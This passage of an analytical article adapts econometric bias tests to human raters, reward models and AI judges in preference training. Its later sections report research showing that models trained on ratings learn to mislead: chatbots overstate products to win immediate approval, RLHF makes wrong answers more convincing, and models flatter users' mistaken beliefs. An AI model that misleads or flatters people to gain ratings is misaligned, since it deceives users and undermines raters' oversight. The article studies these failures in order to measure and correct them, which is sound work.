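The chief values every find and every deterred driver equally. But the borderline drivers in the two groups differ by 10 points, so the test indicates bias against the group that is easier to deter.

Lee and colleagues show that the test needs correcting only when both conditions hold. It remains valid if behavior is fixed, or if officers decide case by case and take drivers' behavior as given, as in Knowles, Persico and Todd's model of highway searches. The corrected test requires an estimate, for each group, of how much behavior changes when the threshold moves. It also requires the rule's overall rates of false positives and false negatives, which are the kind of averages that comparing borderline cases was meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to estimate how behavior responds by comparing decision makers with slightly different thresholds,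 but they expect this to be difficult.

This problem does not arise for a rater who judges one pair at a time, because both responses are already fixed. A developer who writes the rating rules does face it, as the police chief does, because training will adjust the model's answers to those rules. In the earlier example of repeated training, the model endorsed 43% of false beliefs with a threshold of 50%, but would endorse only 29% with a threshold of 60%. A developer might therefore reasonably tell raters to pick an endorsement only if it is at least 60% likely to be right. The endorsing response would then be right in 60% of borderline pairs, and an analyst who expected 50% would wrongly conclude that the raters were biased against agreement. The analyst should instead compare the result with the threshold in the instructions.

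### What a laboratory could do

The simplest step is to narrow the instructions, so that raters are asked to pick the response whose factual claims are more accurate, even if they like the other one better. This would give raters the kind of mandate that Hull assumes. Canay and colleagues think the extended Roy model may be reasonable for loan officers, who have a well-measured goal, good incentives to pursue it and detailed data on past borrowers. Narrow instructions give raters a clear goal but not the incentives or the data, so tone may still influence them. A developer who wants a polite model will also need another source of judgments about tone.

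Separate ratings for accuracy and tone would meet that need and also improve the test. The extended model lets a cutoff vary with anything the analyst can observe, so an omitted payoff stops being a problem once someone records it. In the tone example, the analyst could sort borderline pairs by which response has the better tone, then give the two groups equal weight regardless of how common they are. For the unbiased rater, the average of 30% and 70% is 50%, which correctly indicates no bias. The average is 40% for the rater with a bonus of 0.10 (from 20% and 60%) and 45% for the rater with a bonus of 0.05, so both results now have the right direction and size.

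This correction assumes that a rater gives the same credit for tone to endorsing and disputing responses. It also requires tone ratings free of the bias. If people who like agreement also rate the tone of endorsing responses higher, the correction would bring back included-variable bias. Having other people rate tone would help only if they did not share this tendency.

A laboratory could also measure several criteria, such as factual accuracy, completeness and tone. Gaebler and Goel extend their robust test to decision makers who pursue any overall measure of value, but an analyst who uses that version must decide how much each criterion counts. Checking the criteria one by one in borderline pairs avoids this choice. If a rater has no bias and judges each criterion accurately, the endorsing response's advantages and disadvantages must balance out on average when the rater is indifferent.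 In the tone example, the endorsing responses in the unbiased rater's borderline pairs are 10 points behind on accuracy and ahead on tone by an average of 0.1, and this rater values the two differences equally.

If borderline endorsements were behind on every criterion, no weighting of the criteria could make up the difference. The rater would have to be misjudging the responses or giving credit for something else, either agreement or a quality missing from the list, such as brevity. If the endorsements were ahead on some criteria and behind on others, the result would be inconclusive. The rater with a bonus of 0.05 would go undetected for this reason, since that rater's borderline endorsements are 5 points ahead on accuracy but behind on tone.

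## Missing outcomes and systematic prediction mistakes

Even when a judge cares only about whether defendants return to court, the court can observe that outcome only for the defendants she releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision maker's choices determine which cases have an observed outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as a basic difficulty in improving on human decisions, since the data for judging a new system come from the old one.

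Suppose a judge releases 60% of a certain kind of defendant, and 10% of those released, or 6% of the whole group, fail to appear in court. The other 40% stayed in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court if released. The failure rate for the whole group, if all had been released, could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 46%. An analyst who assumes that detained defendants resemble released ones will estimate 10%, which is too low if the judge detained people after noticing warning signs that nobody wrote down.

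Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which compares judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. When the algorithm would release someone a judge had jailed, they had no outcome for scoring the algorithm's decision. One of their solutions used the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of them commit a crime. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 80, and 9 of them commit a crime. The algorithm jails the ten people it rates as riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 releases. If five of those ten were among the 12 offenders, 80 people remain free and 7 of them offend, two fewer than under the stricter judge. The analyst already has every outcome this comparison needs, because the algorithm only jails people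 whom the lenient judge released.

In one of the study's simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This makes it less likely that the judges did worse only because they were trying to reduce violent crime or racial disparities.

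### Both responses are on file

Most preference data do not have this gap because, as noted earlier, an analyst can check the losing response too. The analyst can therefore draw pairs at random, whichever response won, and calculate how often raters pick the endorsing response at each level of quality. Suppose an expert counts the factual errors in 1,000 such pairs:

| Errors in the endorsing response, compared with the disputing one | Pairs | Raters pick the endorsing response |
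|---|---|---|
| At least two more | 250 | 20% |
| One more | 200 | 41% |
| The same number | 250 | 60% |
| One fewer | 150 | 74% |
| At least two fewer | 150 | 88% |

If outcomes were known only for the responses raters picked, as in a court, the analyst would know that raters had picked 50 endorsing responses with at least two extra errors, but not how many such responses they had rejected. The analyst therefore could not distinguish raters who accept a fifth of these responses from raters who accept nearly all of them. The 60% in the middle row still does not prove bias, because raters may have used agreement as an accurate clue.

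Economists rarely have data that record both the choice and the true state of the world. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, notes that tests for such data already exist, but that researchers have mostly used them in laboratory experiments because the data are hard to collect elsewhere.

The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If a developer checks only the pairs that prompted a complaint, the choice of pairs will distort the result. The developer can check one in ten of the pairs that the endorsing response won and one in fifty of the others, as long as the analyst counts each checked pair ten times in the first group and fifty times in the second.

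### Where the gap comes back

Outcomes are also missing when they can be observed only by using a response. Suppose a user with a sore back plans to rest in bed and asks for advice. One response approves the plan and the other recommends exercise. The user follows one of them, and nobody learns how the other would have worked for the same injury. With two computer programs, a developer can run both and compare the results.

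Random assignment solves part of this problem. The developer can show the approving response to a randomly chosen half of such users and the other response to the rest, then compare the two groups' average recoveries. This comparison shows which response works better overall, but not which was better for a particular user.

Pairs can also be missing altogether. Developers often sample two responses to each prompt from the same model. Suppose the model endorses the user's belief 99% of the time when the user sounds confident and 50% of the time when the user sounds hesitant. Only 2% of the pairs for confident users will contain one response that endorses the belief and one that disputes it, compared with 50% for hesitant users. If the two kinds of user are equally common, 96% of these mixed pairs will come from hesitant users, and the labels will contain very little evidence about how raters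 treat confident users. Unlike a court, the developer can have a model write the missing disputing responses and send the new pairs to raters.

### A test that allows for unknown preferences

When a judge releases risky defendants and jails safer ones, she may have misjudged the risks. She may also think that detention would do some people unusual harm, or know something that the record leaves out. Rambachan's test allows for the last two explanations and identifies decisions that they still can't account for.

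It starts with the judge's unknown preferences. She can make two errors, detaining someone who would have appeared and releasing someone who will not. If she wants to minimize the expected cost of her errors, she releases a defendant whose risk is no higher than

t = cost of a needless detention / (cost of a needless detention + cost of a missed appearance)

A judge's threshold is 50% if the judge considers the two errors equally bad, and 20% if the judge considers a missed appearance four times as bad as the other error. The analyst allows the threshold t to take any value and to vary with some of the defendant's recorded features, such as age. The analyst assumes that the other recorded features influence only the judge's estimate of risk.

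The judge may also have any private information, for example from watching the defendant in court. The only requirement is that her estimates are right on average among defendants with the same recorded features.

The analyst then limits what the missing outcomes could have been. Return to the judge who releases 60% of one kind of defendant, with a failure rate of 10%. A more lenient colleague receives similar defendants, releases 90% of them, and also sees a failure rate of 10%. The colleague's releases produce failures by 9% of all defendants. The 10% she detains could add at most 10 points, so no more than 19% of the whole group would fail to appear. The first judge's own releases account for 6 of those 19 points. Among the 40% she detained, the failure rate is therefore at most

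(19 − 6) / 40 = 32.5%

This calculation does not require the two judges to rank defendants in the same order, unlike the method that finds borderline cases by comparing strict and lenient judges.

The last step is to look for a misranking. Suppose the same judge also releases some defendants of a second kind, and 40% of them fail to appear. If the two kinds differ only in features that may not affect her preferences, she must apply one threshold to both. Some of the released defendants had at least a 40% risk, so her threshold is at least 40%. Everyone she detained must then have had a risk at least that high, yet the detained defendants of the first kind had an average risk of 32.5% at most. She could have done better by releasing more of the first kind and fewer of the second, whatever she thought of the two errors. Her choices are consistent with accurate predictions only if, among defendants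 who share the features that may affect her preferences,

highest failure rate among released ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate among detained

with both sides taken across the features that may affect only her beliefs. Rambachan proves that this condition is exact for preferences of this form. If it holds, some permitted preferences and private information could explain every decision, and if it fails, none could.

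The test treats each judge separately. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges, and Rambachan points out that they could therefore draw conclusions about mistakes only by assuming that all judges had the same preferences and private information. Suppose one judge releases everyone with a risk of up to 10% and another releases everyone with a risk of up to 40%. Together they release some people with a 35% risk and jail others with a 15% risk, although neither judge has misranked anyone.

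### Why the test needs an exclusion restriction

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that certain features may affect a decision maker's beliefs but not their preferences. Without one, the test can't detect a mistake. If every recorded feature may affect the judge's preferences, the analyst can explain the decisions in the example by assuming the judge has a threshold of 20% for the first kind of defendant and 45% for the second. The same approach works for any number of kinds, provided that within each kind the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

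The restriction is also useless without some limit on the missing outcomes. If they could take any value, every detained defendant might have failed to appear if released, and the judge might have known it. Their failure rate would then be 100%, which no group of released defendants can exceed, so she would always pass the test.

Rambachan suggests three ways to choose a restriction. An analyst can follow earlier research, use a law or social norm about what should influence the decision, or try several restrictions and report how the result changes. For ratings, the developer's instructions can supply the norm. If raters are told to judge only accuracy, a response's friendliness should not affect the threshold. But raters may still have preferences that the instructions forbid, so a failed test shows that they departed from their instructions without showing that they misjudged the facts.

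Unrecorded features can also cause a false alarm. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court. If some circumstance made defendants more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to detain them, she could fail the test even if her predictions were perfectly accurate.

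### Judges in New York

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in their New York City data between November 2008 and November 2013. These judges heard 243,118 cases in total. The recorded features would have divided the full dataset into 134,062 kinds of defendant with about four cases each, far too few to estimate failure rates. They therefore trained a model on other judges' releases to predict each defendant's risk, sorted defendants into ten bands, and looked for misrankings between the bands. They repeated this under four exclusion restrictions.

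| Features that may affect preferences | Judges who fail at the 5% level | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

In principle, letting more features affect preferences makes a judge's decisions easier to explain. The higher figures in the last row probably reflect differences in estimation, because the researchers refitted their risk predictions for different sets of features.

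Rambachan's working paper and the published version, Rambachan (2024), both report that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The 20% corresponds to five of the 25 busiest judges and is not an estimate for all 265 judges in the data. The working paper describes the mistakes as errors about failure to appear, while the published abstract refers more generally to misconduct. This difference could matter, because the share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64% when Rambachan and Ludwig also counted rearrests.

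Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Every judge's largest violation involved someone in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and all the judges passed a test limited to the middle bands. Rambachan estimates that an algorithm deciding only the extreme cases on which judges had erred would do at least as well as the judges. If it decided every case, the worst-case result could be up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs the two errors. A developer who finds similar errors in ratings might therefore correct only the labels on clear-cut pairs.

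Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges in the bail system they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. This is another reason to doubt that private information justifies most of the judges' unusual choices.

### A rater who defers to confident users

The same test works for a rater, with the inequality reversed because the rater is looking for the right response. Suppose a rater judges 2,000 mixed pairs on a subject full of popular misconceptions, where confident users are right less often than hesitant ones. An analyst checks every pair:

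| | Confident users | Hesitant users |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rater picks the endorsing response | 700 | 400 |
| Endorsing response is right when the rater picks it | 45% | 80% |
| Endorsing response is right when the rater rejects it | 20% | 55% |

The first assumption is that a user's confidence may affect the rater's beliefs but not the rater's preferences. The rater may still like agreement to any fixed degree, so the threshold for endorsing can take any value, but it must be the same for confident and hesitant users. The endorsements of confident users that the rater picked were right only 45% of the time, so the threshold must be 45% or lower. The endorsements of hesitant users that the rater rejected were right 55% of the time, so the threshold must be above 55%. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so the rater is making systematic prediction mistakes.

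If the rater may instead dislike contradicting people who sound sure of themselves, the evidence of a mistake disappears, because thresholds of 40% for confident users and 60% for hesitant ones are consistent with every figure in the table. The labels are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends only on the exclusion restriction. If the instructions asked for the more accurate response, the labels contain errors under either assumption, since fewer than half of the endorsements picked for confident users were right. Whether those errors come from prediction mistakes or from the rater's preferences still matters for choosing a remedy.

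If the restriction is correct, Rambachan's method also gives a limit on how far the rater's beliefs are from the truth. It assumes that the rater interprets the responses correctly and errs only about how often each kind of user is right. Hesitant users are right 65% of the time and confident users 37.5%, so the odds of being right are 3.1 times as high for hesitant users. The rater acts as if this ratio were at most

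3.1 × (45/55) × (45/55) = 2.1

The rater therefore underreacts to the difference between the two kinds of user, as the New York judges did to differences in risk.

Instead of assuming a restriction, researchers can ask raters what they believe. *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* describes a survey that asked prosecutors how rearrest rates vary with age and criminal history. The researchers linked the survey to cases that had reached those prosecutors almost at random. The prosecutors underestimated how much rearrest falls with age and overestimated how much it rises with criminal history.

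Because the test permits any private information, it can miss large differences in treatment. Suppose confident and hesitant users are each right half the time, and their chances of being right cluster around 50%, as in the earlier example with a = b = 2. A rater who picks endorsements of confident users when the chance that the user is right exceeds 30%, but requires 70% for hesitant users, would still pass. The picked endorsements of confident users would be right 58% of the time, compared with 42% for the rejected endorsements of hesitant users.

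The example also shows why the test needs outcomes for the losing responses. Suppose that endorsing a user meant approving a plan, and that the analyst learned whether a plan worked only if the rater approved it. The last row of the table would be blank, and the rater could not fail the test. Data from a more lenient group of raters who judged similar pairs could fill part of the gap. If this group approved 900 of 1,000 plans from hesitant users and 600 of them worked, at least 280 (47%) of the 600 plans that the first rater rejected would have worked. That is above 45%, but too close to it to rule out chance.

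### Ratings after the consequences

A rater who judges advice before anyone has acted on it has to predict how it will turn out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people rate even an unfinished chain of reasoning by imagining how it will continue. Developers seldom check these predictions. *Position* (2026) notes that training relies on labels from single sessions, and that longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal.

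Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting ratings in hindsight, after the rater has seen the consequences. They are concerned that a model can influence the rater's prediction of those consequences. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a buyer's needs, and a good purchase is worth 1 and a bad one −1, so buying it is worth −0.6 on average. If a chatbot persuades the buyer that the chance is 90%, the buyer expects 0.8 and rates the chatbot highly. An honest chatbot that talks the buyer out of the purchase provides a value of 0, so it gets a lower immediate rating but a higher average rating in hindsight.

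Waiting for real consequences is slow and may harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model plays a customer who consults a chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulation then reveals whether the product met the customer's requirement, and the simulated customer compares two such experiences. Both chatbot responses therefore have an outcome, which is impossible in real use. They collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and trained small chatbots on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of feedback, but the real value of the purchases rose only with hindsight feedback and fell below zero with immediate feedback.

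They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in an online shopping exercise. Each participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about product features they could not see. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the chatbot again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
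|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular until people learned what they had bought. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the first group's overoptimism came from its chatbot's answers rather than from a general tendency to give high ratings. Results from testing raters' predictions on one model's responses may therefore not apply to the next model.

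The experiment is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, but it is an easy case for hindsight. Each product either met the requirement or did not, so a developer could have found the misleading answers by checking them against the product list. Hindsight would be more useful where no such list exists, but simulations are harder to trust there. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot gains nothing by distorting a simulation that is independent of its answers. That removes one incentive to mislead, but a simulation that consistently overrates one kind of advice would still bias the labels. The study also had a small selective labels problem, because participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

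*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected later ratings from real use. Its browser extension asks people to rate a chatbot conversation as soon as it ends. If the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asks whether they would change their ratings. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, who rated 71 of them a second time. Trust ratings changed most clearly and mostly fell, which participants attributed to checking other sources and revisiting their options.

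These results are exploratory. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and participants also rated five other qualities, so the change could easily be due to chance. Conversations that led to no detectable event received no second rating, and a detected event does not prove that the person followed the advice.

People may also lower a rating for different reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences change, so they may come to regret something they wanted or approve of something they disliked. Someone who lowers a rating after a trip may have discovered that the chatbot was wrong about the hotel, or may have stopped enjoying beach holidays. Only the first case is a prediction mistake. A developer who collects later ratings should therefore also record what the person has learned since the first rating.

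## Controlled tests with known answers or a single changed trait

The tests described so far use pairs that the analyst did not design, so an unrecorded difference between the responses can distort the results. Experimenters who control what raters see can prevent much of this by changing only one trait of a response, or by using pairs for which they already know the better answer. Economists have long used the first method to study employers.

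### Identical résumés with different names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Half had names common among white people, such as Emily Walsh, and half had names common among Black people, such as Lakisha Washington. They assigned the names at random, so the two sets of résumés were equally good on average and any gap in employers' responses had to come from the names. Economists call this kind of experiment a correspondence study.

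Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. For 83% of the ads, nobody got a call. Employers favored the white names for 8.4% of the ads and the Black names for 3.5%.

Earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors knew the purpose of the study and could never be alike in every respect. Résumés avoid both problems, but a name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing the callback rates for each name with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relation. They measured only invitations to interview, not job offers or pay.

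In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters used the method to find out which companies discriminate. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, covering up to 125 jobs at each company. The companies contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, only about one of which should be a false positive.

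On average, the companies contacted men and women equally often, but they differed widely, with some favoring men and others favoring women. Raters' opposing biases can cancel out in the same way, and a developer would have to test each rater many times to find them. If a rater picks one version of an otherwise identical response 62% of the time, it takes about 130 test pairs to reliably distinguish this from chance.

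### When equal averages are not enough

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that even a perfect correspondence study can find discrimination where there is none. Neumark sets out their argument and proposes a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

An employer judges an applicant by what the résumé shows and by qualities it does not show. Let x be the visible quality, c the standard for a callback, and σ the spread (standard deviation) of unseen quality in the applicant's group. If unseen quality follows a normal distribution with an average of zero, then

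P(callback) = Φ((x + γ − c) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The term γ is zero for white applicants, and negative for Black applicants if employers mark them down.

Suppose employers mark nobody down for race, but unseen quality has a spread of 1.5 among white applicants and 1 among Black applicants. If the invented résumés fall 1 point short of the standard, employers call back 25% of the white applicants and 16% of the Black applicants. Only applicants with unusually high unseen quality can make up the missing point, and more white applicants have it because their spread is wider. If the résumés are 1 point above the standard, the rates are 75% and 84%. These employers would seem to discriminate against Black applicants in the first study and against white applicants in the second.

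A wider spread also makes callbacks less sensitive to visible quality, and Neumark's correction uses this. Researchers who send both stronger and weaker résumés can compare how much quality affects callbacks in each group, which gives the ratio of the two spreads and lets them solve for γ. The method assumes that a given qualification adds equally to an applicant's value in both groups. Researchers can partly check this if the résumés vary in several ways, because each qualification should then give the same ratio. The method also assumes a normal distribution.

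Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the quality of their résumés. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. They concluded that employers reward Black applicants less for good credentials. Neumark's alternative explanation is that unseen quality varies more among Black applicants, or that employers believe it does.

Neumark estimates that the spread was 15% to 37% wider for Black applicants, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If the résumés were below the employers' standard, a wider spread would have helped Black applicants and concealed some of the discrimination. He estimates that marking down alone reduced Black applicants' callback rate by 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points in the ordinary analysis. These estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to think that unequal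 spreads created the original gap.

### From résumés to responses

In a trait-swap test, an experimenter keeps the content of a response and changes how it appears. They might change its position on the screen, its length, its dialect or the name of its author.

Order is the easiest trait to change because the texts stay identical. Suppose endorsing responses win 66% of the time when raters see them first and 58% when raters see them second. If the two orders are equally common, they win 62% of the time overall, so coming first adds about 4 points. Length is harder to isolate because padding can make a response less clear, and a rater may be right to penalize it.

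A swap also breaks the trait's usual link to quality. If longer responses are usually better, a rater who cannot check the facts is right to treat length as a clue, but will then prefer a padded response to the original. The test shows that the rater relies on length, but it does not show that this made the ordinary labels worse. Developers still need to know about this reliance, because tuning can teach a model to pad its responses.

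Heckman and Siegelman's objection applies to raters as well. Take a rater who reads one dialect less reliably than standard English, so that the errors in their impressions have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The rater also marks the dialect down by half a point. An experimenter has each version of a response compete against the same two rivals:

| | Wins against a rival that is 1 point better | Wins against a rival that is 1 point worse |
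|---|---|---|
| Version in standard English | 16% | 84% |
| Version in the dialect | 23% | 60% |

An experimenter who used only the better rival would conclude that the rater favored the dialect. Neumark's method gives the right answer with two rivals. Applying the inverse of Φ to the win rates gives −1 and 1 for the standard version, and −0.75 and 0.25 for the dialect version. The dialect version's values are half as far apart, so its errors are twice as large. Multiplying their average, −0.25, by 2 recovers the half-point penalty.

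The experimenter could also ask a rater to compare the two versions directly. Their content is equal, so if the rater's errors are symmetric, the rater favors whichever version wins more than half the time. But every such pair is a borderline case, so a tiny preference can decide nearly all of them. Raters who see the same text twice may also guess the experiment's purpose.

### Prefixes and dialects in reward models

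Researchers can easily run thousands of swaps on a reward model. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". They trained a reward model on legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes as the preference labels, and it favored the copy with the woman's opening about 90% of the time. In a similar test, it favored an answer beginning "I am black" over one beginning "I am white" 79% of the time.

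Kumar and colleagues added the openings to pairs of different answers to see whether these preferences could outweigh real differences in quality. Without any opening, the model agreed with people's choices on 79% of pairs. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points when the better answer had the woman's opening and the worse one had the man's, and fell by 9 points when the openings were swapped. The preference therefore had less effect on these pairs than on identical answers, where it decided nine in ten comparisons.

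Reward models built on seven different language models all showed large effects, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign that the bias comes from the preference data. They reduced the bias by adding altered examples to that data. However, the reward model also favored answers with either opening over answers with none, 93% of the time for the man's opening and 99% for the woman's, so it apparently rewarded personal statements in general. The test lacks a control that compares unrelated statements, such as "I am a tenant" and "I am a landlord", which would show whether differences this large appear between any two openings. Real answers also rarely begin this way, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

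In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used software to translate 1,843 test prompts and their responses into African American Language. The models' average accuracy fell from about 78% on the originals to 74% on the translations, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models.

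This looks like the unequal reliability behind Heckman and Siegelman's objection. If errors are normally distributed and the quality differences between responses stayed the same, a drop this large means the models' errors were about 20% larger for the translations. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but below it when the text was translated.

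All 17 models also gave higher average scores to responses in mainstream English than to their translations into African American Language, even when the user's message was in African American Language. Tuning a model with these scores would therefore discourage it from replying in the user's dialect. Some users may prefer replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

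Some of the effect may come from the translation. In an earlier check of part of the software, speakers of the dialect rated its output 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.0 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. On these, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no significant preference. But most of these texts were social media posts, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt, so the results may not predict how the models treat chatbot responses. Pairs of chatbot-style responses written by speakers of both varieties would be better evidence.

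### Why agreement is hard to isolate

An experimenter can't change whether a response endorses a belief without changing its content. A response that agrees that muscle turns into fat makes a different claim from one that disagrees, and only one claim is true, so a rater who prefers one response may be reacting to its accuracy. Adding or removing "you're basically right" keeps the factual content the same, but it tests the effect of that phrase rather than the effect of agreement itself.

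One way around this is to change what the user says they believe. Take two responses, one explaining that muscle and fat are different tissues and the other claiming that unused muscle becomes fat. Some raters see them after a message from a user who holds the true belief. Other raters see the same responses after a message from a user who holds the false one. Suppose the true response wins 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of 1.39 and 0.41 in score. If the values of accuracy and agreement simply add up, then

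accuracy + agreement = 1.39

accuracy − agreement = 0.41

Accuracy is therefore worth 0.90 and agreement 0.49.

The raters may still be using the user's belief as a clue to the right answer, perhaps correctly. To check, the experimenter can tell a randomly chosen half of the raters which response is true. If those raters believe what they are told, any remaining effect of the user's belief can't come from uncertainty about the facts, so a taste for agreement becomes the more likely explanation. The responses must read naturally after both messages, so they can't include explicit praise or correction.

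### Pairs with a known better answer

A developer can also mix pairs with known answers into the raters' normal work and count the errors in each direction. Suppose the user is right in 500 of 1,000 such pairs, the raters know this proportion, and true and false beliefs are equally hard to judge. Suppose also that the raters wrongly pick the response that disputes the user in 15% of the pairs where the user is right, and the one that agrees with the user in 30% of the pairs where the user is wrong.

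Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, converts these error rates into a threshold. It assumes that raters' impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread in both kinds of pair. If z is the inverse of Φ, the distance d between the averages of the two distributions, and the cutoff k measured from the midpoint between them, are

d = z(0.85) + z(0.70) = 1.56

k = −(z(0.85) − z(0.70)) / 2 = −0.26

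The threshold for endorsing is then

1 / (1 + exp(−d × k)) = 0.40

so the raters pick the endorsing response whenever it seems at least 40% likely to be right. The robust outcome test would also detect this bias, but would not measure it.

The result depends on what raters believe about the test pairs. Raters who think 60% of the users are right would make exactly the same errors with a threshold of 50%. If 60% is correct for their normal work, the test would make accurate raters look biased. The developer should therefore either tell raters the proportion in the test or match the test pairs to their normal work.

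Sharma and colleagues gave early evidence of both kinds in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In existing preference data, they found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite this as a sign that raters contribute to sycophancy, although it has the weaknesses of any regression on traits. Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes preferred well-written responses endorsing a common misconception to correct ones. That evidence is stronger because the better answer was known. The reward-model tests by Shapira and colleagues suggest that the problem persisted in 2026.

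In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors that paid raters noticed with those found in a more careful check. Raters missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. However, the datasets that Movva and colleagues later analyzed suggest that people do not always prefer an assertive style.

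In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 points on the programming tasks. Liang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their shopping experiment.

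This doesn't mean that the raters had become more biased, because the wrong answers had become harder to recognize. A count of wrong approvals alone cannot distinguish harder questions of judgment from greater leniency, so a developer also needs to know how often raters approve correct answers. Test pairs built from an old model's mistakes may be too easy, so the developer should keep adding mistakes made by the current model. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the exact error rates may not apply to newer ones.

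### When the rater is an AI model

When AI models act as judges, they often seem to favor answers they wrote themselves. Researchers usually measure this on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right. But a judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognize the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the rival's answer. The self-preference is the difference:

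self-preference = support for own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer

where support is the probability that the judge votes for the answer.

On one mathematics test, Llama 3.1-8B's average support for its own wrong answers was 33%, about 5 points lower than its support for other models' wrong answers, so there was no sign of self-preference. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B supported its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 points more than it supported other models' wrong answers, but this result comes from only 20 questions.

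Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that difficulty in judging the answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. After accounting for this difficulty, about half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. Two wrong answers can still differ in quality, but the results were similar when the researchers used only pairs with the same wrong answer. The results for open-ended tasks are less certain because the researchers used other AI models to judge which answer was better.

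The same control would help measure human raters' preference for agreement. In the example with 1,000 test pairs, raters picked false endorsements 30% of the time. If they also picked equally false responses 22% of the time when the user had expressed no opinion, only 8 of those 30 percentage points would be due to agreement.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran trait-swap tests on five AI judges released in 2024 and 2025. One test compared text formatted with features such as headings and lists to plain text with the same content. Another compared answers to versions padded to nearly three times their length. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the version named first than the other, in percentage points.

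| Judge | Formatted over plain | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +40 | +44 |
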